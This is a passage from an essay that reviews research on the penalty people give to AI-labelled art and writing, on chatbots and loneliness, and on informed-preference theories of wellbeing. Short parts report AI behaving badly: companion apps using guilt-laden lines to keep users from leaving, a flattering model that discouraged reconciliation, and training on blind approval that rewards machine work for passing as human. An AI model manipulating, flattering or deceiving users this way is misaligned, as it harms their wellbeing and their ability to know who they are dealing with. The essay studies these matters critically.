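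That correlation does not establish that effort explains the label effect. If believing that more effort went into a story strongly increased enjoyment, cutting the estimate from about two and a half hours to six minutes should have made the story clearly less enjoyable, but it didn't. Something else about the AI label may have offset the loss, such as surprise at what a machine can do in six minutes. Or enjoying the story may have led people to conclude that somebody had worked hard on it.

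Bellaiche and colleagues found similar evidence for paintings in *Humans versus AI* (2023). They randomly labelled AI-made paintings as human-created or AI-created, and people rated the ones labelled human-created higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The label's effect on liking and beauty varied with how much effort people saw in the painting and how much it seemed to tell a story.

Raj and colleagues favour a different explanation, that readers find machine writing inauthentic. They measured perceived authenticity in eight of their experiments and used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. The AI label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points overall. Of this, 0.292 was associated with lower perceived authenticity, and the remaining 0.034 was not significantly different from zero.

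The statistical pattern is strong, but the researchers did not vary authenticity itself. They told some people that a machine had written a story, and right afterwards asked everyone how authentic it seemed. If readers take "authentic" to mean that a person wrote the story and meant it, the analysis only restates the penalty. In three of the earlier experiments, adjusting for perceived effort also removed the penalty or even reversed it, so authenticity is not the only variable that can account for it.

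The explanations lead to different predictions. If readers value effort, they should also rate a poem lower when a person dashed it off in six minutes, and they should mark a story down less when someone laboured over it with an AI than when the AI wrote it alone. Readers gave no such partial credit in the experiment with the prize-winning stories, although they may have assumed that the AI did most of the work.

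A preference for authenticity is closer to a preference about where a work comes from. If a reader wants a poem about grief to come from someone who has grieved, extra work by a machine can't satisfy that. But a human ghostwriter who had never lost anyone might disappoint the same reader, so even this preference may be for a particular kind of author rather than for humans in general.

### How much the penalty varies

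*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that statistically combines the results of many others. The experiments it covers compared people's reactions to visual art they believed AI had made with their reactions to art labelled as human-made or left unlabelled. De Rooij sorted the results into three groups. By convention, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of about 0.5 is moderate.

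| What viewers judged | Studies | Separate effects | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and value, such as liking, beauty and awe | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, such as intent, skill and profundity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

The larger effect on meaning makes sense because whether someone intended anything by a picture, or needed skill to make it, depends partly on who made it. A viewer who lowers these ratings after reading the label may therefore be responding sensibly to new information. The label gives no such reason to lower a rating for colour, because an identical image is equally colourful whoever made it. The result for perception comes from only six studies, and viewers who had come to dislike a picture may have rated it lower on every question.

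Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the penalty was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. Pictures of recognisable things had a smaller penalty on meaning than abstract pictures, but a larger one on emotion.

De Rooij thinks the age difference may reflect a generational shift and compares the resistance to AI with early hostility to photography, which faded. But people may also come to care more about human makers as they get older, so the age difference alone can't show that attitudes are changing. De Rooij also criticises many of the experiments for presenting AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as a material. A more realistic description might reduce the penalty for pictures, although describing AI as a person's tool did not reduce it for writing in Raj's experiments.

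*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a broader meta-analysis, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people in areas ranging from financial advice and medicine to robots and entertainment. On average, people responded somewhat less favourably to AI than to a human (d = −0.21). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so a small overall penalty is fairly certain.

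The *prediction interval*, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study of a similar kind, is far wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. At the lower end, a randomly chosen person would respond better to the human than another person would to the AI about 80% of the time. At the upper end, the AI would get the better response about 71% of the time. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as is assumed in the analysis, about a third of them favour the AI. Hardly any of this spread comes from chance differences between samples. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people will react in a particular case, and a developer could not make up for missing data on source preferences by subtracting 0.21 from the score of every machine-made output.

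Some of the differences in this analysis bear on source preferences:

- When the AI performed worse than the human, the average effect was −0.53. When they performed equally well, it was still −0.23.
- When the AI performed better, the average was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.
- The penalty was −0.27 when the human was an expert and about zero when the human was not.

The second part of the first result comes close to testing for a source preference, which means finding out what people want when quality is equal. However, these results compare different studies, and the studies with an equally good AI may have differed in other ways.

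The penalty also depends on study design. It was twice as large when the same people judged both sources (−0.38) as when separate groups each judged one (−0.19). *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes a similar pattern in art, where the label effect weakened substantially when people did not have to compare human and AI work directly. Seeing AI-labelled art also made people judge human-labelled art as more creative. So part of the apparent penalty for AI work may be a bonus for human work that appears only when people have AI in mind.

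Zehnle and colleagues also found that the penalty was smaller in newer research. It averaged −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in studies from 2020 on. For emotional responses, the category closest to enjoying a story or a picture, it shrank from −0.60 to −0.17.

The label effect may have shrunk because people grew used to AI, because the AI improved, or because researchers began asking about different things. If familiarity is the reason, some of today's effect is a reaction to novelty and will fade. But the analysis includes no studies after 2023, so it covers little research on chatbots that write fiction. Raj and colleagues saw no decline between March 2023 and June 2024, though fifteen months may be too short to detect one.

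### Guessing who made it

In all these experiments, participants were told who had made the work. Pictures and poems often circulate on social media without that information, and people form their own view of who made them.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared the two situations using *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version for 30 of these styles. Each of 556 people then read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

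| Labels | People chose the AI's passage | AI judges chose the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human results correspond to an average source penalty of about 0.28. Correct labels subtract roughly that amount from the AI's lead, and swapped labels add it. The penalty is a little over half the 0.5 implied by Ovsyannikova's experiments on compassionate replies. A smaller penalty is plausible here because the question was whether a passage sounds Cockney.

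The AI judges were 13 language models that did the same task, and their penalty was about 0.72. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned people's attitudes to machine-made work in training, partly from developers' preference data, but the experiment doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who used an AI judge in place of human raters and told it the source would probably overestimate how much people mind machine-made work.

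Without labels, people tend to think a person made the work they like. The best evidence comes from a 2024 online test by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them. On average, people got about 61% of the 50 right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed responses from the 9,152 people who also named a favourite picture and judged who made it.

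These people thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time. Everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to people in general, and for how readily each person answered "human", Chen and colleagues put the difference at 22.1 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures, and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4).

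The test also asked for people's opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Of those, thought a human made it | Did both | Favourite more likely to be judged human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% | 24.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% | 24.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% | 22.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% | 21.0 |
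| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% | 16.6 |

More than a third of those who thought worst of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. This group was the most accurate overall, so they weren't careless. Sceptics about source preferences could take this as proof that people who dislike AI art are prejudiced about its quality. That is probably true of some of them, because respondents were asked about artistic merit. Others may have had a source preference. Chen and colleagues note that the survey did not separate such preferences from opinions about quality.

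### Does liking cause the belief, or the belief the liking?

In the picture test, people named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they already thought humans had made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment in which the ratings came first.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used five poems by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky and five that ChatGPT wrote in the style of other poets. In one part of the experiment, 230 people rated each poem and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones (5.30 vs. 4.18 out of 7) and more often judged them to be written by a human (61% vs. 55% of the time).

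Porter and Machery attribute this to the simplicity of the AI's poems. Non-experts find them easier to understand, and may mistake a difficult poem by T. S. Eliot for incoherent machine output. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this taste in his response, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The high ratings show what general readers liked, but a critic could reasonably deny that they show which poems are better.

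In the reanalysis, each extra point a person gave a poem was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that they judged it human. The rise was about the same for human and AI poems. People rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be by AI, after adjusting for differences between poems and between raters. In another part of the experiment, telling people that a named poet, rather than an AI, had written a poem raised its rating by a similar amount, 0.81 points.

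Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. One is that people may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, in which case their own guesses would affect them as labels do. This fits the poetry labels and the last column of the table, where the link is strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art.

People may also reason in the other direction and take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a human made it. If a picture moves them, they may think someone must have had something to express. That would explain why the link remains large among people who admire AI art, who have less reason to enjoy a picture more for being human. Some participants gave this reason explicitly. When people's written explanations mentioned qualities such as beauty, soul or meaning, they had judged the picture human 80% of the time. But only 1.7% of the explanations of pictures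 used such words, and far more cited technical flaws.

A third possibility is that something else about the work raises both judgements, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate. Recognising famous paintings can't explain the link, because the link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before, and it held for AI-made pictures too. Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent. An earlier experiment randomised which question came first and found the link either way, but a desire for consistency would produce the same result.

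The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may be true. To help tell them apart, Chen and colleagues propose giving people an unrelated reason to feel good, then pointing it out to half of them. If people treat their pleasure as evidence that a human made the work, those told about the unrelated reason should rely on that pleasure less.

### Training on liking when the source is hidden

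These findings suggest a problem for approval-based training, although none of the studies tested this. If a developer trains a model on blind ratings of pictures or poems, the outputs people like best may also be the ones they most often mistake for human work.

If believing that a person made a work increases enjoyment, training on human approval rewards anything that helps a machine's work pass as a person's, which is a case of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe. If people instead believe a work is human-made because they enjoy it, the training rewards only what people enjoy, but the more it succeeds, the more people will be wrong about who made the work.

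The 22.1-point difference can't establish this by itself, because it compares one person's reaction to a picture with other people's reactions to the same picture, whereas training favours outputs that please many people at once. There is less evidence about whole works. Readers liked ChatGPT's poems more than the poets' own and more often thought a person had written them. In the picture test, the most popular favourite was an AI-made café scene, which 69% of respondents thought a person had made, compared with 42% for the average AI-made picture. Ten poems and one set of 50 hand-picked pictures are not much to generalise from, and the picture test's organiser had screened out AI images with obvious defects.

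The problem also requires raters who don't know the source. Someone who picks one of four pictures from an image generator knows that a machine made all of them, so any fixed penalty for machine-made work applies equally to all four, and no mistaken belief inflates the ratings. But if a developer trained on likes for unlabelled pictures on social media, some likes would come from people who wanted a picture by a person and thought they had found one. The developer would count those likes as approval of a machine's work.

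## Do people fare differently over weeks when a machine provides the comfort?

A rating given minutes after reading a reply can't measure how the person is doing a month later. If comfort from a person does lasting good that isn't apparent during the conversation, even hedonists have a reason to prefer it. The woman who lost her job might enjoy a chatbot's reply more than her sister's clumsy one, yet be less lonely next month if her sister had answered. Her wish to hear from her sister would then be a rough guide to how she will feel later. A developer could give that wish weight without deciding whether a deception that nobody notices can harm anyone.

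This argument depends on how people fare, and those who get their comfort from machines might feel just as well after months of it as those who get it from other people.

### A peer, a chatbot or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran the most direct test, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have just left their friends and family. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes the design. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year, some chatted with a bot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. All filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, before the study and on day 15.

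The researchers tried hard to make Sam a good companion. They based its instructions on research into what makes a friend supportive, so it acknowledged feelings, asked follow-up questions and responded warmly to good news. In an interview with Stephanie Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said that Sam also had a memory and could pick up a conversation about a barbecue from three days earlier.

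The changes in loneliness in the table come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The table also includes figures Li gave Hepburn on who kept chatting when the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week.

| Daily activity | Fall in loneliness | Carried on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | about 9% | 33% |
| Chatting with Sam | about 2% | 14% |
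| Writing one sentence | about 2% | 3% |

Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. But Sam eased negative mood more than journaling did, and when a GPT model scored the messages from about 2,000 daily conversations, Sam's expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. A developer who judged the messages by their empathy would have picked Sam over the students, just as readers in the shorter experiments rated AI replies higher.

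The experiment has three weaknesses. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, as Karina Petrova notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026), and this may have given them a head start. The groups were small. A simple comparison of two groups of 100 reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the chatbot in either direction. The two students in a pair influenced each other, so their scores carry less information than those of two unconnected people.

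### Relief that does not build up

Earlier results looked better for chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*.

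In another of their experiments, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely. Further tests suggested that feeling heard was the main reason. A chatbot that was helpful but showed no empathy reduced loneliness only a little, and one the researchers had made useless did not reduce it at all, according to the business school site Knowledge at Wharton.

These findings and Li's don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues looked mainly at how a conversation changed people's feelings at the time. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas writes that the benefit returns with each day's use but does not accumulate. Someone can therefore feel less lonely after every chat for two weeks and still be as lonely on day 15 as on day 1. Li compared the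 chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom for a while.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that people underestimated how much the chatbot would help them. Some people who say they want a human may be making this mistake. But if they tried a chatbot, they could also mistake relief after one conversation for a sign that they would be less lonely in a month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for three weeks. Some spent at least 10 minutes a day with a companion chatbot and others played word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported more desire to connect socially than the word-game players after one week (1.95 versus 1.46) and after two (1.94 versus 1.49). The chats may have made them want company, or reminded them of what they were missing.

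At least one trial was more encouraging. In a six-week experiment described in De Freitas's review, students who used an AI companion designed to support well-being became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. A chatbot's design may therefore matter a good deal. But students who receive a new app may expect it to help, and that expectation could account for part of the benefit. Journaling and word games are better comparisons than receiving nothing because they also give people something to do every day.

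### Adding AI conversations to ordinary life

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a far larger experiment. They asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. The conversations could be about experiences, feelings, goals or worries.

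The people who had the daily conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Mia Osmonbekov's article in Fortune, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), reports that the experiment included 12,365 people and that those who had the conversations also spent less time with friends and family. Yet on average they rated the conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, so someone who looked only at those ratings would have thought the month had gone well.

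The harm may have been small for most people. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect on loneliness were that size, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than one from the control group about 52% of the time. The experiment could therefore detect an effect that few participants would notice in their own lives. It could also find harms that Li's study of 296 students had little chance of detecting, so the two results are compatible.

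Members of the control group kept their existing AI habits, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), and nobody asked them to talk to a person instead. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people add AI conversations to ordinary life, and does not compare a machine's comfort with a human's. Talking to a sister about one's worries every day for a month might also make some people brood. The researchers had listed rumination as a possible harm before the trial began.

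Many participants in the French study would also not have chosen to use a chatbot. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated AI support above human support only if they had wanted the AI. So the French result may be too pessimistic about people who seek out a chatbot or use one only when they feel the need.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment in 2025. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also varied whether the conversations were personal. These assignments made no significant difference to how people fared. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, as 404 Media also reports. But people chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have been lonelier for other reasons. As De Freitas points out, everyone had a chatbot, so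 the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants who took it saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

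Comfort was probably a small part of what these people gave up, since 84.4% said they used AI mostly for productivity. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Asking a person about a spreadsheet can apparently lead to a conversation that does the asker good, even if they would never say they wanted spreadsheet advice from a human. Participants knew which group they were in, though, and may have expected a break from AI to make them more sociable.

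### Following users for a year

Two research teams have followed people who were already choosing for themselves between human and machine comfort, but no experiment has assigned people to one or the other for a year. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Vladimir Hedrih reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) that of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys and 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially at any given time.

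People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small. He thought the pattern suggested a feedback loop but declined to call it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be driving both.

Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and moves, but a marriage can cool for years without any event that a survey would pick up. A man in such a marriage might start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by autumn, even though he would have felt that way without it. The result also depended on the measure. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader scale of social connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader scale measures a stable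 part of how people see themselves, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for much of the link.

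This fits the idea that chatbots crowd out friends, but the researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether chatbot use or the loss of human contact came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot, all in the same few months. Once the analysis accounted for people's initial well-being and current chatbot use, their involvement with chatbots a year earlier did not directly predict their later well-being. The estimated effect through lost human contact was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. And 63% of the original participants did not return, perhaps including those who had got bored with chatbots and those who were doing worst.

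### Why a person might do more good

The displacement explanation is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. It fits the extra dinners alone in France and the busier social lives of those who gave up ChatGPT. Louis Fréget suggested to Fortune that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out". Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that a single chat with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

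Displacement explains Li's result less well. The students who chatted with Sam did no worse than those who wrote one sentence a day, so Sam does not seem to have reduced their human contact much. The other group differed because they gained some. A survey by the French research centre Crédoc also fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation. It found that people who use AI for emotional support have more active social lives than average, but that this use does not relieve their loneliness. Their busier social lives may partly reflect their age, since this kind of use is common among people under 40, and they might have been busier still without the chatbot. Even so, many of them evidently have plenty of people to see.

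A chatbot can lead to more human contact. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then had half of them prepare for it with an AI. Those people were more likely to have the conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

If a machine's comfort is harmful mainly because it displaces comfort from people, a chat at three in the morning, when every friend is asleep, would do little harm. A wish for comfort from a person would then be a good guide to someone's interests when there is a person to talk to, but a poor one when the alternative is lying awake alone.

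Li favours a different explanation, that people need to give support as well as receive it. She told UBC that with a chatbot, "You never have the chance to give something back". The students in her experiment expressed much less empathy to Sam than to their human partners. This fits her explanation, but the researchers did not vary the opportunity to give support. They could test the idea by telling some students only to listen to their partner and others only to talk, then seeing which group became less lonely.

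De Freitas doubts that chatbots leave people with nobody to care for. Companion apps often present their characters as having needs and troubles, and users respond. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" If people become less lonely because they feel needed, a developer could supply that feeling too. A hedonist would have to judge such a product by its results, including the care it diverted from lonely friends and relatives. Someone who thinks the source of comfort matters in itself would add that the user's kindness to the character helps nobody.

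A fellow student can also offer more than conversation. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details, and Li mentioned that even a slight acquaintance can introduce someone to a wider circle. All the students in her experiment knew whether they were texting a person, so the benefit could have come from believing that someone was there. Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt closer to an AI when they thought it was human, so a disguised machine might also have made Li's students less lonely, at least until one of them suggested meeting. Only a real person could meet them or introduce them to friends. On a view that counts only experience, these later benefits are the best reason to care whether the person is real.

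None of these weeks-long trials grouped people by whom they wanted to hear from. Li's result averages students who might have chosen a peer with students who might have chosen Sam, so it doesn't show that those who prefer people benefit most from them. The students who became less lonely were in the group most likely to continue afterwards, which is a small sign that preferences and benefits go together. But some of them may have continued out of politeness to a peer, a reason that wouldn't apply to a chatbot.

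### People with few others to talk to

The evidence is weakest for isolated people, who have the strongest case for machine comfort. Most of the students in Li's study were not very lonely to begin with, according to Petrova, and a university is full of people to meet. Dunn, the study's senior author, said that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. She has also said that whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people is an urgent and unanswered question.

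The available findings are mixed. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of research by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that daily chats gave lonelier people more relief, though the relief was temporary. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. Such an improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often join a programme when they feel especially bad and then recover somewhat anyway.

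Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who turn to AI companions for emotional support. This is a correlation, and people with few friends may confide in a chatbot most when their lives are going badly.

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. The comparison assumes that the person can tell when better food is available. An isolated man who feels a little better after each evening's chat may stop looking for company he could have found, or he may need the chat to get through the evening. We can't tell from the experiments with students which is more likely.

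A useful trial would compare a chatbot with human contact that isolated people could realistically get. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes and listen with empathy. Researchers could offer some isolated people calls like these, others a chatbot and the rest neither. They could also ask everyone at the start which they would prefer, then follow them for months after the calls ended to see whether the people who wanted a human gained most from having one.

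## Which preferences about the source deserve weight?

Researchers could ask isolated people who they want to hear from, but some answers would rest on mistaken beliefs. A man may refuse a chatbot because he remembers how clumsy they were ten years ago. A woman may choose a chatbot because she thinks her friends are tired of hearing about her troubles, when they would be glad if she called. Both preferences seem to deserve less weight than they would if the beliefs behind them were true. Because of cases like these, many philosophers count only informed preferences.

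### What someone would want if they knew better

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a version of this test in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in the 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. A person's *manifest preferences* are those that show in their behaviour, even if they come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true preferences* are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi wanted society to go by true preferences, but he did not want experts to replace people's aims with better ones. He argued that when we say someone wants a thing that is bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at some deeper level.

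Harsanyi allowed that people's deeper wants may be for things other than pleasure. He wrote that when he gave a friend a present, his main purpose seemed to be the friend's pleasure, not his own. A preference about who provides comfort can therefore pass his test even if satisfying it makes nobody feel better.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt turned the test into a procedure in which the person calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and sees which desires survive. On Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for someone is instead what a fully informed version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. A fully informed woman might understand her troubles so well that she no longer needed comfort from anyone, but she could still advise her actual self, who would feel alone with a machine's reply, to call a friend.

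David Enoch objected that this approach lacks a rationale. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. But if people's desires are what make things good for them, there is no independent fact for the desires to match, and so no apparent reason to correct them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that people can still be wrong about what an option would really be like. Someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, in a sense wants only the marriage she imagines.

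Sobel's answer works well for preferences about the source, because who wrote a message is a fact about the message. If a woman wants a reply because she thinks her sister wrote it, but it was automatic, she wants something other than what she got.

### Who would be doing the choosing?

Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that nobody could have "all the relevant facts." One of his examples is a person comparing her possible first kisses. She would have to experience each as a first kiss, which she could no longer do after having one of them. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes two ways around this. The informed self might live through the possible lives in turn and remember them all, but the memories would change what the later lives were like. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts could conflict, and there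 would be no way to tell which one to trust.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, described in a review by Norlin (1995), that an informed adviser may not care about the same things as the person she advises. Someone who hates chocolate need not order it just because an imaginary chocolate lover would. Similarly, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, but the woman lacks that empathy and may be unmoved by advice that depends on it.

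Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of obtuseness, whereas trying two ice creams doesn't change a person's character. Someone able to appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

Whether people prefer human or machine comfort may depend on which they have lived with. A man who has confided in a chatbot for ten years might have little patience with friends who interrupt him, but if he had spent those years confiding in friends, he might find the chatbot's patience empty. The political theorist Jon Elster saw a drawback in experiencing both options before choosing. In *Sour grapes*, another essay in the 1982 collection, he imagined people who spend every second year of their childhood in the countryside.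 They would make a better-informed choice about where to live, but would have "less substance as persons".

Defenders of the test have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati never proves the adviser impossible, and that a milder version of the test could rely only on what the person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that people are already motivated by their ideals about what sort of person to be, so the adviser can take those ideals into account. A commenter on Gwern's outline suggests that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable.

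I would not expect anyone to discover by this method exactly how much of a life should go through machines.

 The test is much more useful for a single reply, where it only requires correcting one false belief at a time.

### Choosing the human and liking the machine's words

A student like those in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues mostly picks the human's reply but feels more heard when she reads the AI's. Her ratings don't prove her choice is a mistake, because that depends on why she made it. The table lists facts that might change her mind, and facts that might change the mind of someone who prefers the AI.

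| Fact | She wants a person, and might change her mind if… | He wants a machine, and might change his mind if… |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | she expects the machine's to be worse | he expects people to give unwanted advice |
| Effort | she imagines someone thinking about her for an hour | he thinks a friend would find him a burden |
| Whether the AI feels anything | she is sure that it doesn't | he believes that it cares about him |
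| Lasting effects | she expects a chatbot to leave her lonelier | he expects the relief after each chat to add up |

The evidence on these facts is uneven. If the student's only reason was that she expected to feel more heard by a human, her own ratings count against it. She may be wrong about the writer's effort, because research assistants wrote many of the human replies in advance, without thinking about her in particular. The two-week trial by Li and colleagues gives her some support on lasting effects, but the students in it got to know a real peer, while she would get one reply from a stranger. Nobody has settled whether an AI system feels anything.

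Other facts should not change her preference. If she wants another person to know what happened to her, it doesn't matter whether most people prefer the machine's wording or whether she could pick out the human reply without a label. The same goes for the participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues who waited for a human reader and expected no reply.

The man's preference can be just as well informed. He may know that his friends would be kind and would not mind the trouble, and still prefer to work through a humiliation without anyone worrying about him. If so, telling him how much his friends care gives him no reason to change his mind.

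*Do people want empathy from AI?*, the experimenters' article for general readers, seems to support something like this view. It stresses respect for individual preferences about the source and suggests that AI could supplement human empathy without replacing it.

### Is the preference a bias?

Some of the label effect is clearly a bias, as when a label changes how people rate a picture's colour. Readers who find identical sentences less coherent under one label are also making an error, perhaps because a general dislike of machine writing affects all their answers. Some readers in the experiments by Raj and colleagues may have made this error.

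A label showing whether medical advice came from an AI or a person can be reasonable evidence of how reliable the advice is. A patient who has often caught a chatbot making mistakes has reason to doubt its next answer. Her doubt becomes a bias if she keeps it after a doctor has checked the answer and found it sound.

Being cared for is different, because it requires someone who cares. If a woman values a message as a sign that somebody was concerned about her, she can learn from the label whether anybody was. She isn't misjudging the message when she values it less after learning that a machine wrote it.

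A researcher could test the difference by showing a reader two sets of ratings she gave the same text, once labeled as human-written and once as AI-written, and asking whether she stands by both. She would probably want to correct her coherence scores if they differed, but she could keep different scores for how cared for she felt without contradicting herself. Since the same reader might do both, a mistake about coherence doesn't show that her wish for a human author is also a mistake.

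People can also be biased in a machine's favour. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT seemed to express equal empathy for people from different groups, but this observation came from the researchers' own trial prompts, not a systematic study. Someone who chooses a chatbot because they think machines are impartial should reconsider if careful testing shows that this one is not.

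Beliefs about machine minds may be biased too. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) cite research in which people denied mental capacities to animals more readily than their own stated standards allowed. They suspect a similar favouritism towards humans in the debate about AI. If a person's preference depended on such a denial, their own standards would give them grounds to revise it. Such a bias wouldn't show that current AI systems feel anything.

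Hiding the label can remove all these distortions and leave the true preference when people are only trying to learn what something tastes like, as in a blind test of ice cream. Sobel describes tasters who clean their palates between flavours and try them in varying order, without even the test's designer knowing which flavour is which.

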